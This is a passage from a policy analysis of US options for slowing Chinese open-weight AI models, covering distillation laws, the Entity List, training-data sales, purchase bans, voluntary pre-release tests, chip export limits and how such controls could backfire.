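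ln 2 / (ln *k* + ln *g*) = 0.69 / 3.96 ≈ 0.18 years, or 2 months.

Both estimates may be too high. Officials are taking comments on the rule until 19 January, which gives Moonshot a reason to emphasise the damage. Smaller updates can also matter more than major releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came closest to closing the window on Mythos Preview, was a further-trained version of K3 that arrived about 100 days after K3's weights. But such training also takes a lot of computing, so tighter limits might slow updates too.

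Other developers would also limit the gain. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 111 days further behind the closed frontier at release than K3.1 Pro was. If every Chinese open model disappeared and American developers changed nothing, open models' lag in general ability would therefore grow by about 3.6 months. Slowing only Moonshot would achieve less, because Z.ai or DeepSeek might publish first.

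### Laws against copying

Existing law is poorly suited to stopping distillation. Huxiu explains that American prosecutors have trouble reaching people overseas under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that under trade-secret law a developer would struggle to prove that a rival gained a particular ability from its model's answers. A White House memorandum has classed foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat.

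Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions to deter foreign companies from such campaigns and create a public list of offenders. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reported in late July that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the bill without objection. Huxiu had reported earlier that month that the whole House had passed it, probably confusing this with the committee vote. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called on the government to pass it. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

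Hansen argues that the bill would keep new technology from foreign rivals and so give American developers more time to make their models safe. According to 何, critics object that the bill's definition of distillation relies too much on breaches of a company's terms of service. A company can change these private contracts whenever it likes, so it could in effect decide what counts as a sanctionable act. The critics want to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source work and safety research.

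They also worry that the list of offenders could depend on accusations from AI companies that nobody has independently checked. They propose that the government publish a summary of the evidence against each company. Outsiders could then catch errors like the mistakes over dates in September's joint advisory before a company lost its suppliers over them.

Sanctions would do little to stop the copying directly, because the people involved already use false accounts and resellers. They would instead put pressure on a company by threatening its other business. Moonshot, which has been negotiating with American cloud companies, has more to lose than a developer that earns little abroad.

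### The Entity List

The most common proposal is to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argues that the administration already has several tools. The administration nearly added DeepSeek to the list over the company's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Trump and Xi. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed nobody in response to the distillation accusations.

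One Chinese developer, Z.ai, has been on the list for longer. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025, when it was usually called Zhipu. The company has since raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange and published GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the last of which built working exploits for Firefox. It might have done even better without the listing, but the listing did not keep it from following the frontier closely. A listing also does not stop anyone from downloading a company's models, because it restricts what Americans send to the company, not what the company publishes.

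Some of the help Chinese developers get is easier to restrict by law. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, points out that American companies sell training data to Chinese developers and argues that existing law could stop them. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also found that American firms help supply this data. These sellers operate openly and must obey American law, so a licence requirement would bind them in a way it can't bind someone with a thousand fraudulent accounts. Developers could still buy data elsewhere or make their own, and nobody seems to have estimated how much time the American data saves them.

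### Government purchases and voluntary tests

Zhou describes a policy that combines companies' technical defences, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open models. Purchase bans can protect agencies from hidden flaws in a model, but they have little effect on misuse, because criminals don't buy through the government and losing some government customers won't stop a developer from releasing its models.

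The House committee worries that the United States could repeat its experience with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of network equipment. Congress heard warnings about them in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is more useful for understanding dependence than misuse, because nobody can remove a downloaded model from the computers of people who want to keep it.

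On 3 December, The Washington Sun reported that members of Congress were considering tightening the chip export limits further as part of the annual defence bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

The government relies on voluntary tests for closed models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their frontier models before release, but the agreement has no means of enforcement and leaves out open-weight models, according to the aggregator Gentic News. The tests can reveal a dangerous capability early enough for a developer to add a filter or give defenders access first. Leaving out open models is a serious gap because only the developer of a closed model can still fix a problem after release.

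### How controls could backfire

Each of these measures acts on only part of the problem:

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | What it could delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 4E091 | Rescinded, never enforced | Leaks of copies stored abroad | Thieves, published weights |
| Limits on overseas data centres | In force since 19 November | Followers' training | Followers outside China |
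| Model Theft Act | Not passed by mid-November | Distillation | Hidden accounts, proof |
| Entity List for distillation | No listings by mid-October | Followers' training | Does not stop publication |
| Voluntary tests | Agreed with some companies | Unsafe releases of closed models | Open models |

Export controls and other legal brakes can't recall a model that is already public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing governance systems are not equipped for this problem. A government can act before publication, but only against developers within its reach. The United States can't forbid Moonshot to publish in China, but it can use export controls to make the company's next model slower or more expensive to train.

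Limits on chips may also make copying more attractive. A developer short of computing power has to choose its experiments carefully, and it can learn what works from a rival model's answers. A shortage can also encourage open release. A company like Moonshot that lacks the chips to serve all its customers can publish its weights and seek a share of what other companies earn from running the model. This side effect is plausible, but nobody has shown that it outweighs the delay to training, and DeepSeek favoured openness before chips became so scarce.

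Supporters of controls can reply that a follower still needs chips to use what it copies. The bureau argued in 2025 that even someone who works out a model's design can't train the weights without thousands of advanced chips. This argument is weaker for fine-tuning an existing model, which takes far less computing than training a new one. Supporters can also say that even a partial delay is useful. Two or three extra months would have covered the 71 days that the PHP project took to get from a reported attack to a fix.

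China has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against its AI companies. It showed in 2025 that it can retaliate strongly, by restricting exports of rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need. The White House's hesitation over DeepSeek suggests that the risk of a wider dispute already limits how far Washington will go. China could also restrict exports of its own AI technology. If that included the weights of its best models, defenders would have more time to prepare before those models' capabilities spread, but American companies that rely on the models would suffer.

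The House committee's recommendations conflict. It wants to penalize illicit extraction, which would slow the development of Chinese open models, and also to build a competitive American alternative. A strong American open model would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could download it as easily as a Chinese one. American law would apply to the developer, however, so the government could require tests or a delay before the developer released the weights.
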